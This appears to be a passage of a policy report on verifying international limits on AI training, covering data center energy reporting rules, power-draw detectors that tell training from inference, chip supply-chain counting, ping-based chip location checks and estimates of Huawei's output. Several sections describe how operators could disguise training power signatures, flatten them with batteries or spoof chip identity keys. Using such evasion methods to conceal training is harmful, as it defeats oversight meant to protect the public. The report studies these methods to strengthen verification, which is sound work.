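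A bill from Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia goes further. It would require EIA to collect and publish information on data centers, including their owners and energy use, with fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report (Edwards 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). Vindman introduced the bill in late October, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless this Congress passes it first.

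### What grid reliability rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding technical standards for the grid, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve. As of early December 2026, these standards do not require data centers to provide data, but NERC has proposed rules that would.

In May 2026, NERC sent grid companies its highest level of alert about large computing loads. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the companies had to answer 33 questions by August 3 but did not have to take the actions NERC recommended. In July, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until December 31 to submit binding standards.

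NERC's August draft would require both the owners and the operators of large computing sites to register. The proposed standards apply to loads of at least 50 MW that connect to the grid at 100 kV or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). They passed an industry ballot in October. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November.

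These rules are meant to prevent sudden losses of load like the one in July. Maksimov argues that registration would give grid operators the simulation data, protection settings and real-time consumption profiles they now lack. Real-time profiles would be far more useful for monitoring than an annual total, and their rapid fluctuations may show signs of training. But the data would go to grid operators, so a treaty monitor would need separate permission to see them.

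PJM has also proposed a register of large electricity users. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, says PJM could cut these users' power during shortages. 商傳媒 reports that FERC has approved a register of users of 50 MW or more, with utilities supplying the names. The register would include factories as well as data centers, but it would greatly narrow a search for an undeclared site on that grid.

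### Confidential contracts

*Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, says that contracts between data centers and utilities are often confidential, and that landowners and public officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements. So an outsider may know that a utility is building a substation without knowing who will use it or how much power the customer has agreed to buy.

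Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle for the government of the country where the data center is located. Regulators can often read contracts that the public cannot, and a government that agreed to a training limit could require utilities to share meter readings for declared sites. Without the host government's cooperation, a foreign government can monitor energy use only through public records or remote sensing. Any readings the host government supplied would also need checking, perhaps against a meter installed by the monitoring body.

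### Power that bypasses the meter

Even a complete set of utility records can miss much of a site's electricity. If a data center generates half its power on site, the utility's meter records only the other half. A site with no grid connection has no utility meter, and it would seem to fall outside NERC's proposed rules, which depend on the voltage of the connection. EIA's proposed survey would cover such a site because it uses the design capacity of the computing equipment. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) notes that questions about energy sources can show how much of a site's demand comes from the grid and how much from its own generation.

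Air permits fill part of this gap. In the United States, an operator generally needs a permit before installing gas turbines or large diesel generators, and the application lists the machines and their expected emissions. Permits for backup generators are useful even at a site that runs entirely on grid power, because operators often buy enough generators to carry the whole site. The generators' combined capacity, which usually includes some spare, then gives a rough ceiling on the site's peak demand.

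Air permits can still give a wrong or incomplete picture of a site's power supply. At Southaven, the turbines on site differed in number and type from those in the permit. At Abilene, most of the power was to come from the grid. Solar panels and batteries need no air permit.

An analyst can learn more about power use from gas deliveries. A plant that turns 34 percent of the energy in its fuel into electricity needs about 23 million cubic feet of gas a day to produce a steady 100 MW. Operators of interstate pipelines in the US must post daily the amount of gas scheduled for delivery at each point. If a delivery point serves only a data center's power plant, an analyst can use that amount to estimate the plant's average output for the day.

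This works only in some places, because many delivery points serve a whole town, and pipelines that stay within one state, which are common in Texas, generally don't have to post the same data. The analyst also needs to know the type of plant. The most efficient plants reuse their exhaust heat and convert about 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so the same amount of gas could produce 100 MW at one site and over 170 MW at another.

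### Europe and China

The European Union already has a reporting requirement like the one EIA is proposing. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report each year to a European database. The reports give each data center's location, owner and operator, its total energy use, and the energy used by its IT equipment. The first reports were due in September 2024. Uptime Institute, a data center consultancy, expected that publishing the European figures would push EIA to act, perhaps as early as 2024.

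The European Commission keeps data on individual sites confidential and publishes totals for each country and the EU. The directive also requires operators to publish information, but they can withhold trade secrets. Data centers that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, which would matter a great deal if a government wanted to train a military model. European officials have better records than American officials do today, but the rules give a foreign observer little information about any particular site.

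In China, state-owned grid companies hold the meter readings and do not publish them by customer. The National Energy Administration publishes national consumption figures for broad sectors, which are too coarse to identify a data center. Local authorities sometimes post energy reviews or environmental assessments for new projects, which can include the developer's expected electricity use. These documents describe plans, as American permits do, and the authorities can stop posting them. At Abilene, Epoch AI could compare permits with statements by the developer and the owner of the chips. For a Chinese site, an analyst may have at most one planning document to compare with the satellite images.

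## Telling training from other computing by its power draw

Even a complete record of a data center's electricity use can't show whether its chips were training a model or answering users' questions, which developers call inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a proposed international agreement that would restrict or ban training above certain thresholds but allow inference, which runs on the same chips. To enforce such a rule, a monitor would have to know what the chips in a busy data center are doing. Power draw can help, because it changes from second to second in ways that depend on the work.

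### Why training has a rhythm

In each iteration of a large training run, every chip works through its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange results so that they all begin the next iteration with the same updated model. They draw a lot of power while calculating and much less during the exchange. Because thousands of chips do this in step, the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls with each iteration.

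In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate that a training run on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, a drop of 80 percent. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume a drop of about 30 percent, roughly once a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose power swings repeat at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. Ko and Zhu note that measurements from the newest data centers are not public, so outsiders will find it hard to tell what is typical.

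Inference has no such shared rhythm, because users send requests at unpredictable times and some answers take much longer than others. At any moment, different servers are at different stages of their work, so the rises and falls in their power draw partly cancel out. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3 percent of the maximum power rating unused at its peaks, compared with about 21 percent for inference. Inference also follows its users' daily and weekly patterns, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes, while a training run can stay near full power for months.

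### The experiment on one chip

Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these readings once a second on nine GPU models and built a detector that recognised training with 98.2 percent accuracy. On the hardest disguised workloads, the detector's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent. An operator who controls the software could also falsify the readings, which is a good reason to measure power from outside the chip.

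Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They clamped a probe around the chip's power cables and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models, each during inference and three types of training, and twenty-five non-AI workloads.

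Their detector first decides whether the chip is doing AI work and then whether that work is training or inference. It relies mainly on how strongly the current varies at different frequencies. Training is easiest to recognise when the chip updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power dips.

On models it had not seen before, the detector classified 97 percent of recordings correctly. Accuracy can mislead when one class is larger than the others, and 510 of the 930 recordings were of training. A detector that labelled everything as training would be 55 percent accurate. Gargiulo and Kulp also report a macro-averaged F1 score, which corrects for this. For each of the three classes (training, inference and non-AI work), the F1 score is:

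F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of recordings the detector assigns to a class that actually belong to it. Recall is the share of recordings in a class that the detector finds. The macro average is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector scored 0.955 out of a possible 1, while a detector that labeled every recording as training would score 0.24.

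They then made 680 recordings of training that they had altered in four ways to look like inference. The share that the detector classified as training depended on the data it had learned from. The ranges show the uncertainty across the seventeen models.

| Recordings the detector learned from | Three of the disguises | Hardest disguise | Hardest disguise, with an added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised work only | 74–100% | 30–74% | 90–100% |
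| Undisguised work and the other three disguises | 99–100% | 48–88% | 98–100% |
| Everything, but from other language models | 100% | 86–100% | 100% |

The middle row is the most relevant to a treaty, because an operator could use a disguise that the monitor has never seen. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the added rule, which looks for the power dip during the parameter update, to catch the hardest disguise. The 48 to 88 percent without that rule is therefore a better guide to how the detector would handle an unfamiliar disguise. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

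These are real measurements, but they cover only one chip running models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Every recording of undisguised training included at least one complete parameter update. In a large run whose iterations last tens of seconds, a five-second recording could miss the update altogether. A monitor would also need access to the servers to attach the probes, and probably a continuous presence at the site.

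The detector did almost as well with much slower sampling, at 1/256 of the original rate, or about 39,000 readings a second. But a meter for a whole facility might take only about ten readings a second.

### Following the rhythm of a whole data center

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether one such slow meter could be enough to detect training. It would miss the details of each chip's work but could still pick up the rhythm that thousands of chips share. They had no power data from a real facility, so they tested the idea on simulated data.

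The training part of the model comes from Ko and Zhu. Each run has its own rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 iterations a second, and computing fills 55 to 80 percent of each iteration. Kimpson and colleagues made the rate drift, because slow chips and congested networks change the pace of real runs. They also added a model of inference, which Ko and Zhu lacked, built from a steady load, irregular fluctuations and short bursts when prompts arrive. In each simulated data center, one large job accounted for 90 percent of peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to determine whether the large job was training or inference.

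A test that looks for one fixed frequency can lose a drifting rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes:

1. Cut five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame, measure how strongly power varies at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second.
2. Divide the strength of each frequency by the median for its frame and take the natural logarithm. A high value means that the frequency stands out.
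3. Find the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency from each. The path earns the value of every frequency it passes through and loses one point for each step of 0.0625 cycles a second that it moves between frames.
4. Divide the path's total by the number of frames. Raise an alarm if the result is above a threshold that only 1 percent of recordings without a large training run exceed.

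A path loses points when it jumps, so it scores higher on training, which produces a strong, slowly moving line, than on inference, which produces scattered peaks.

When the operator made no attempt to hide, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of training runs, even with the largest drift. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98 percent of runs with no drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift. The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, it detected only 33 percent of runs. The hourly readings that utilities collect from large customers would therefore be useless for this.

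Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at 46 settings in total. The tracker caught at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise they found escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. But by combining weak evidence over a day, they caught 87 percent of runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. Watching for longer would probably not catch many of the rest, because for almost all of them the evidence was not accumulating.

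The disguise did not slow the chips, but it made the training less efficient. In a small experiment on a model with 30 million parameters, the operator needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. The overhead for a frontier model is unknown. If it were similar, it would be large but not prohibitive, because frontier training compute has recently been growing fast enough to nearly double in about five months.

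### What an alarm would mean

The tracker detects a regular rhythm, which other kinds of computing can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads other than training, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Three classifiers, which used the tracker's score or other features of the power trace, labelled each of the five as training at least 97 percent of the time. An alarm would therefore justify investigating a site but would not prove a violation.

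A rule with a compute threshold creates a further difficulty. It allows small training runs, which have rhythms of their own, so the monitor also has to estimate how large a run is. Total energy use is a weak guide to this, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found. They divide a machine's energy use into three parts:

total energy = energy for declared computing + energy for undeclared computing + overhead

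A power meter measures only total energy use. The energy per operation depends on details the meter can't show, such as the number format the chip uses, so the same total can correspond to very different amounts of computing.

Kimpson and colleagues used measurements of A100 chips to calculate how much undeclared computing could be consistent with a power reading. Their upper limit was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, which can exceed 1 because chips work faster in simpler formats. That limit is cautious, but they also found a schedule of work that could hide at least 0.41 of capacity. The upper limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest extra conditions, such as letting the monitor rerun the declared work. Without such conditions, power readings are better evidence of the kind of computing than of its amount.

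### Smoothing and mixed workloads

The tracker works only if the regular swings in power draw during training can be detected at the meter. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) argues that they should be, because chips working in step produce the same jump in power at the substation and the grid connection. But large swings can damage grid equipment, so operators have good reasons to smooth them out even if they aren't trying to hide training.

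*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), a paper from the company that runs the cluster, describes software that keeps chips drawing power during the pauses in training. The training pulses disappeared from the cluster's power trace, and performance fell by less than 3 percent. This is a serious problem for the claim that hiding training greatly reduces performance, since routine engineering removed the visible signal with a small fraction of the loss caused by the disguises. But a trace that looks smooth may still contain a faint rhythm. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated similar smoothing, their tracker caught every run. Nobody seems to have tried the tracker on data from a cluster that uses such software.

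Batteries could remove the rhythm more thoroughly. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype for a server rack that uses a battery and electrical filters to spread a sudden drop in power over thirty seconds or more. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a battery large enough to flatten the whole load, but they accept that one would erase the signal at a meter on the grid side of the battery. They suggest placing the meter between the battery and the chips, or metering the battery itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the monitor needs meters there too, so it needs much more access to the building.

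The power draw of some real training runs may also fluctuate too slowly for the tracker as tested. In a power trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their prototype, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart, or 0.045 cycles a second, while the tracker's search starts at 0.3 cycles a second. A monitor could search for slower rhythms, but it would need longer frames.

The evidence on mixed workloads is also incomplete. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the large training run's share of power to as little as 20 percent, and the tracker still caught every run. But the rest of the power went to other training and fine-tuning jobs, whose power draw also has a rhythm. Their classifiers also recognised a run that shared the load equally with unrelated work. A site that spends most of its power serving users, and little on training, would be a harder test.

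Neither detector has yet been shown to work on a real AI campus. The H200 experiment relied on details of the current that a facility meter would not record, and the facility study relied on simulated power. The most useful next step would be to measure power at the chips and at the facility's meter at the same time, during known training and inference. Kimpson and colleagues plan a study with an external meter but do not yet have the hardware. Vercellino and colleagues have published power measurements of H100s taken every tenth of a second, but they too used a model to scale these up to a whole facility.

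### Readings from the public grid

Utilities already have some instruments fast enough to follow the rhythm of a training run's power draw. NASPI, a grid-measurement group funded by the US government, reports that phasor measurement units are widely used to detect oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 cycles a second. That range includes the tracker's entire search band.

These instruments have already picked up unusual behaviour at data centers. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) analysed several months of data from the Virginia utility Dominion Energy and found an oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 cycles a second coming from a data center. Mughees and colleagues think it probably came from power-supply equipment, so it gives little indication of what the chips were computing. Vanfretti (2026) describes another case on Dominion's grid, in which power swings at a data center's substation looked like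 grid instability until a longer record showed that the data center's own load was cycling.

In both cases, analysts studied a known problem near a data center. Finding a training run this way would be harder, because the instruments measure the combined effect of everything connected nearby. Mughees and colleagues say grid operators generally can't tell which of several neighbouring facilities is the main source of an oscillation. As with meter readings, a foreign government would normally need the host country's cooperation to get the detailed recordings.

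## Counting chips from the factory to the owner

Observers can also count AI chips directly, and the best place to do so is the factory, long before the chips draw any power. Making an AI chip takes several specialised steps, some of which only one to three companies in the world can do. Counting gets harder once the chips pass to server makers, resellers and data centers.

### From the lithography machine to the data center

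The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. ASML sells a few dozen a year and reports the number to investors. Manufacturers also use the machines to print phone and laptop chips, so the number in operation gives only a loose upper limit on how many AI chips can be made. That limit doesn't cover Chinese production, because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes its advanced chips with older machines.

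TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced logic, the processors that do the arithmetic. Its output follows a simple formula:

working processors = wafers × processors per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of processors that pass testing. TSMC knows all three numbers, while outsiders have to estimate at least the first and the last.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Each chip model uses a fixed number of stacks, so memory sales can be used to check the processor count. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Advanced packaging is probably the best single place to count AI chips, because phones and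 most other electronics don't need it.

After packaging, the chips spread out quickly. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that chip designers often don't sell to the final user, and that a chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller.

| Step | Who does it | What an observer could count | What remains unknown |
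|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, for EUV | Machines sold | How much of their output is AI chips |
| Advanced logic | Mostly TSMC | Wafers and working processors | Whether the customer is a front for someone else |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks sold | How many are in storage |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished AI chips | The final buyer |
| Server assembly | Many companies | Servers and serial numbers | Where the servers go after sale |
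| Resale | Many distributors and resellers | Invoices and customs records | Later sales and false paperwork |
| Installation | Data center owners | Chips in racks, given access | Sites that nobody has declared |

### Why location is harder than production

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitors could track every new AI chip under a treaty, from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility, and that the parties could halt production at any factory whose output monitors could not track. They think this is feasible because so few factories are involved and a secret factory able to make frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to build. But they assess only technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Halting TSMC's production of AI chips would be one of the most expensive measures a treaty could require.

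Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Their reasons include that the chip supply chain is narrow and that covert sites may be hard to detect.

Tracking new chips doesn't locate the millions already sold. Owners can move a chip any number of times after it leaves the factory, and no public register records the moves. Eight H100s cost $272,000 at release and fit in one server. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters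 report that US authorities had hidden trackers in some high-risk shipments.

Chip companies have an older method of tracking chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees watching a production run and following the sealed crates to their destination. This is expensive even for one run, and the tracking ends at delivery.

### Estimating sales and owners from company accounts

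Private researchers can't see the factories' counts, so they start from money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists its sources as earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news coverage. For a company that sells its chips, the basic calculation is:

chips sold = chip revenue ÷ average price

Revenue is usually public, but chip prices rarely are. Revenue of $10 billion means about 294,000 chips at $34,000 each, or 400,000 at $25,000 each.

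Google uses many of its own TPUs instead of selling them, so Epoch AI tracks shipments from the supplier, Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, growing faster than the number of chips because more of them were newer models.

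To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI divides up Nvidia's revenue:

1. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026.
2. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among the largest cloud and internet companies.
3. It compares the result with each company's capital expenditure and makes small corrections. For example, it raised Meta's share for the past year.
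4. It assigns each company a matching share of Nvidia's chips, excluding models made for China, and adjusts for the lower prices that large customers pay.

Epoch concludes that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

In mid-2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's data to show how much of the world's stock of AI chips had a known owner. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to specific companies. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

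Epoch traced these chips only in a loose sense, by dividing revenue among likely buyers rather than following the chips to a building. An error of half a percentage point in the total would be about 100,000 chips, enough for a training run like Grok 4's if they were H100s. The estimates are accurate enough to compare Microsoft with Meta, but not to detect that one cluster's worth of chips is missing.

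The total is also out of date. Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone equal 4 percent of it. Far more chips have a known owner than a known location. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its data center database hold less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

Customs records can also show where chips are, though only by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines them with estimates of domestic production and finds that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Importing and exporting countries sometimes record different values for the same trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that the server imports China recorded from Malaysia were worth several times the exports Malaysia recorded.

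A chip can also be sold without being installed anywhere. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. An estimate of sales would include these chips, which a survey of data centers would miss.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and declared site. Somebody would have to check that the entries are true. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple way to do this, in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start immediately, but only where the host country lets inspectors in.

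CSET's researchers compared physical inspections with four alternatives: posting chips to an inspector, inspecting them by video, using inventory software, and having chips report their own location. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location checks met all four criteria.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

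greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 30 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it appear closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, concludes that this makes the method hard to fool, although it is much less precise than GPS. IAPS also thinks chip companies could add it cheaply, with software alone.

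The main weakness is the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, for instance by having a device near the server reply in the chip's place. They think chips would probably need better protection against tampering, particularly if the adversary is a state.

A missing ping response is also hard to interpret. The H200s in Hong Kong could not answer a ping while boxed, but neither could a broken chip or one in a secret data center with no outside connection. Even if the H200s were switched on, it would be hard to tell from response times whether they were in Hong Kong or across the border in Shenzhen, because a few dozen kilometres adds less than a millisecond.

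CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. It still recommends inspections as a follow-up. That seems right for a treaty too, since an inspector can find out why a chip has stopped responding to pings.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

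Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that inspections or statements from companies could satisfy the bill instead of pings. The choice of method greatly affects how much the law would reveal, because CSET's criteria would rule out a company's unsupported statement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill calls the inspections "periodic", and that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

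As of early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. In November, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that on December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a set of chip measures for the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three export-control bills. Congress had not yet released the final text.

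The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had said the opposite in private, in the words "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions, so Foster is the only source for the remark. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on H100s. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several kinds of check that could be in place within about a year. The evidence favours Foster's view that Nvidia could build a working check, but prototypes don't show whether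 it would withstand a government determined to defeat it.

Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) mentions Fleet Intelligence, software Nvidia already offers that data center operators can install to monitor their own chips. Because it is optional, an operator with something to hide can choose not to install it.

The bill would be only a partial model for a treaty. Its requirement applies to chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing capacity is. It also would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

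### Estimating Chinese production

Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and SMIC manufactures most of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in the past year as China's main source of new AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Huawei is not listed on a stock market and discloses much less about its sales than Nvidia does. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives the company's expected revenue for 2026, but outsiders can't convert that figure into a number of chips without reliable prices.

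Analysts therefore also estimate chip numbers from factory production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024, mostly the 910B model, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C. It describes SMIC's yields as poor and says that SMIC uses only a small part of its capacity for Ascend chips because phone processors are more profitable. SMIC could quickly shift more capacity to Ascend chips, so production could rise without a new factory that would be visible by satellite.

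Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910B chips by the end of March 2026. This is broadly in line with SemiAnalysis, but Epoch's sales data draw partly on analysts' estimates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The total of about 1.5 million is larger than the 1.12 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to all Chinese owners, a count that includes Nvidia chips, so their figure for China is probably too low.

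Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to how many chips SMIC can make, because Huawei also had dies made by TSMC. Dies are the pieces of silicon that contain the processors, and Huawei used another Chinese company as a front to obtain about 3 million of them, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). RAND estimates that their combined computing power equals that of roughly 1 million H100s. A 910C uses two dies and a 910B uses one, so all the chips in Epoch's estimate would have needed about 2.4 million dies. TSMC's dies could have supplied them all if every die worked. The case also shows a limit of counting at the factory, since TSMC could count the dies exactly and still not know who they were for.

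Memory may be a better constraint to watch. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. For 2028, it projects that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total lead of about 99 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Errors in the wafer count would do little to change this conclusion, but it depends on a forecast of how fast China's memory makers will expand.

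### Huawei's data center in Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI published *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of a large Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips in operation. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about a fourteenth of Colossus 2's.

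Cottier and Bye worked from high-resolution satellite images they had bought of the campus, and did not see any of these chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone had few or no cooling towers, so they were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with a combined capacity of 286 MW of IT power according to Epoch's cooling model.

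Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies building capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area, which lowers its estimate for the four buildings to about 216 MW. Moving fans suggested that three of them, accounting for 170 MW, were running by August 2026. The fourth passed a completion check in September, according to the local government, and Epoch expects it to start operating in late December.

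Converting megawatts to chips depends on Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales. Cottier and Bye assumed that chips start work four months after Huawei sells them, and used this lag to estimate which models each building holds. They estimated a mixture of the two models for the first building, which opened in June 2025, and only the 910C for the others. They rate the 910C at 0.76 of an H100.

Estimates of computing capacity depend heavily on which chips the analyst assumes. Colossus 2 gets about 1,175 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, while the figure in the Horinger estimate is about 476. An analyst who assumed that the Chinese buildings contained the same chips as Colossus 2 would have estimated about 200,000 H100-equivalents from the same satellite images, instead of 81,000. Epoch's 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, much wider than its usual margin for power.

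As a check, Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger had used 11 percent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, which they consider plausible. A share above 100 percent would have exposed a mistake. But the 11 percent result can't confirm the sales figure, because they had already used that figure to choose the chips.

Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Even so, it holds less than 8 percent of the Ascend chips that Epoch thinks Huawei has sold. The rest are in other data centers, in storage or awaiting installation, and the sales figures can't show how many are in each group.

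## What chip smuggling cases reveal about tracking

US export controls are a real-world test of whether anyone can track AI chips after they are sold. Sending the most advanced chips to China requires a licence from the Commerce Department, so buyers without one have a reason to hide where their chips are going, and manufacturers and officials have a reason to check. Since November 2025, federal prosecutors have announced at least five cases of diversion, the movement of controlled chips to an unauthorised buyer or country. The prosecutors' documents describe the checks that companies and officials made and how the defendants allegedly got around them.

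### The Super Micro case

The largest case by far concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds machines around Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

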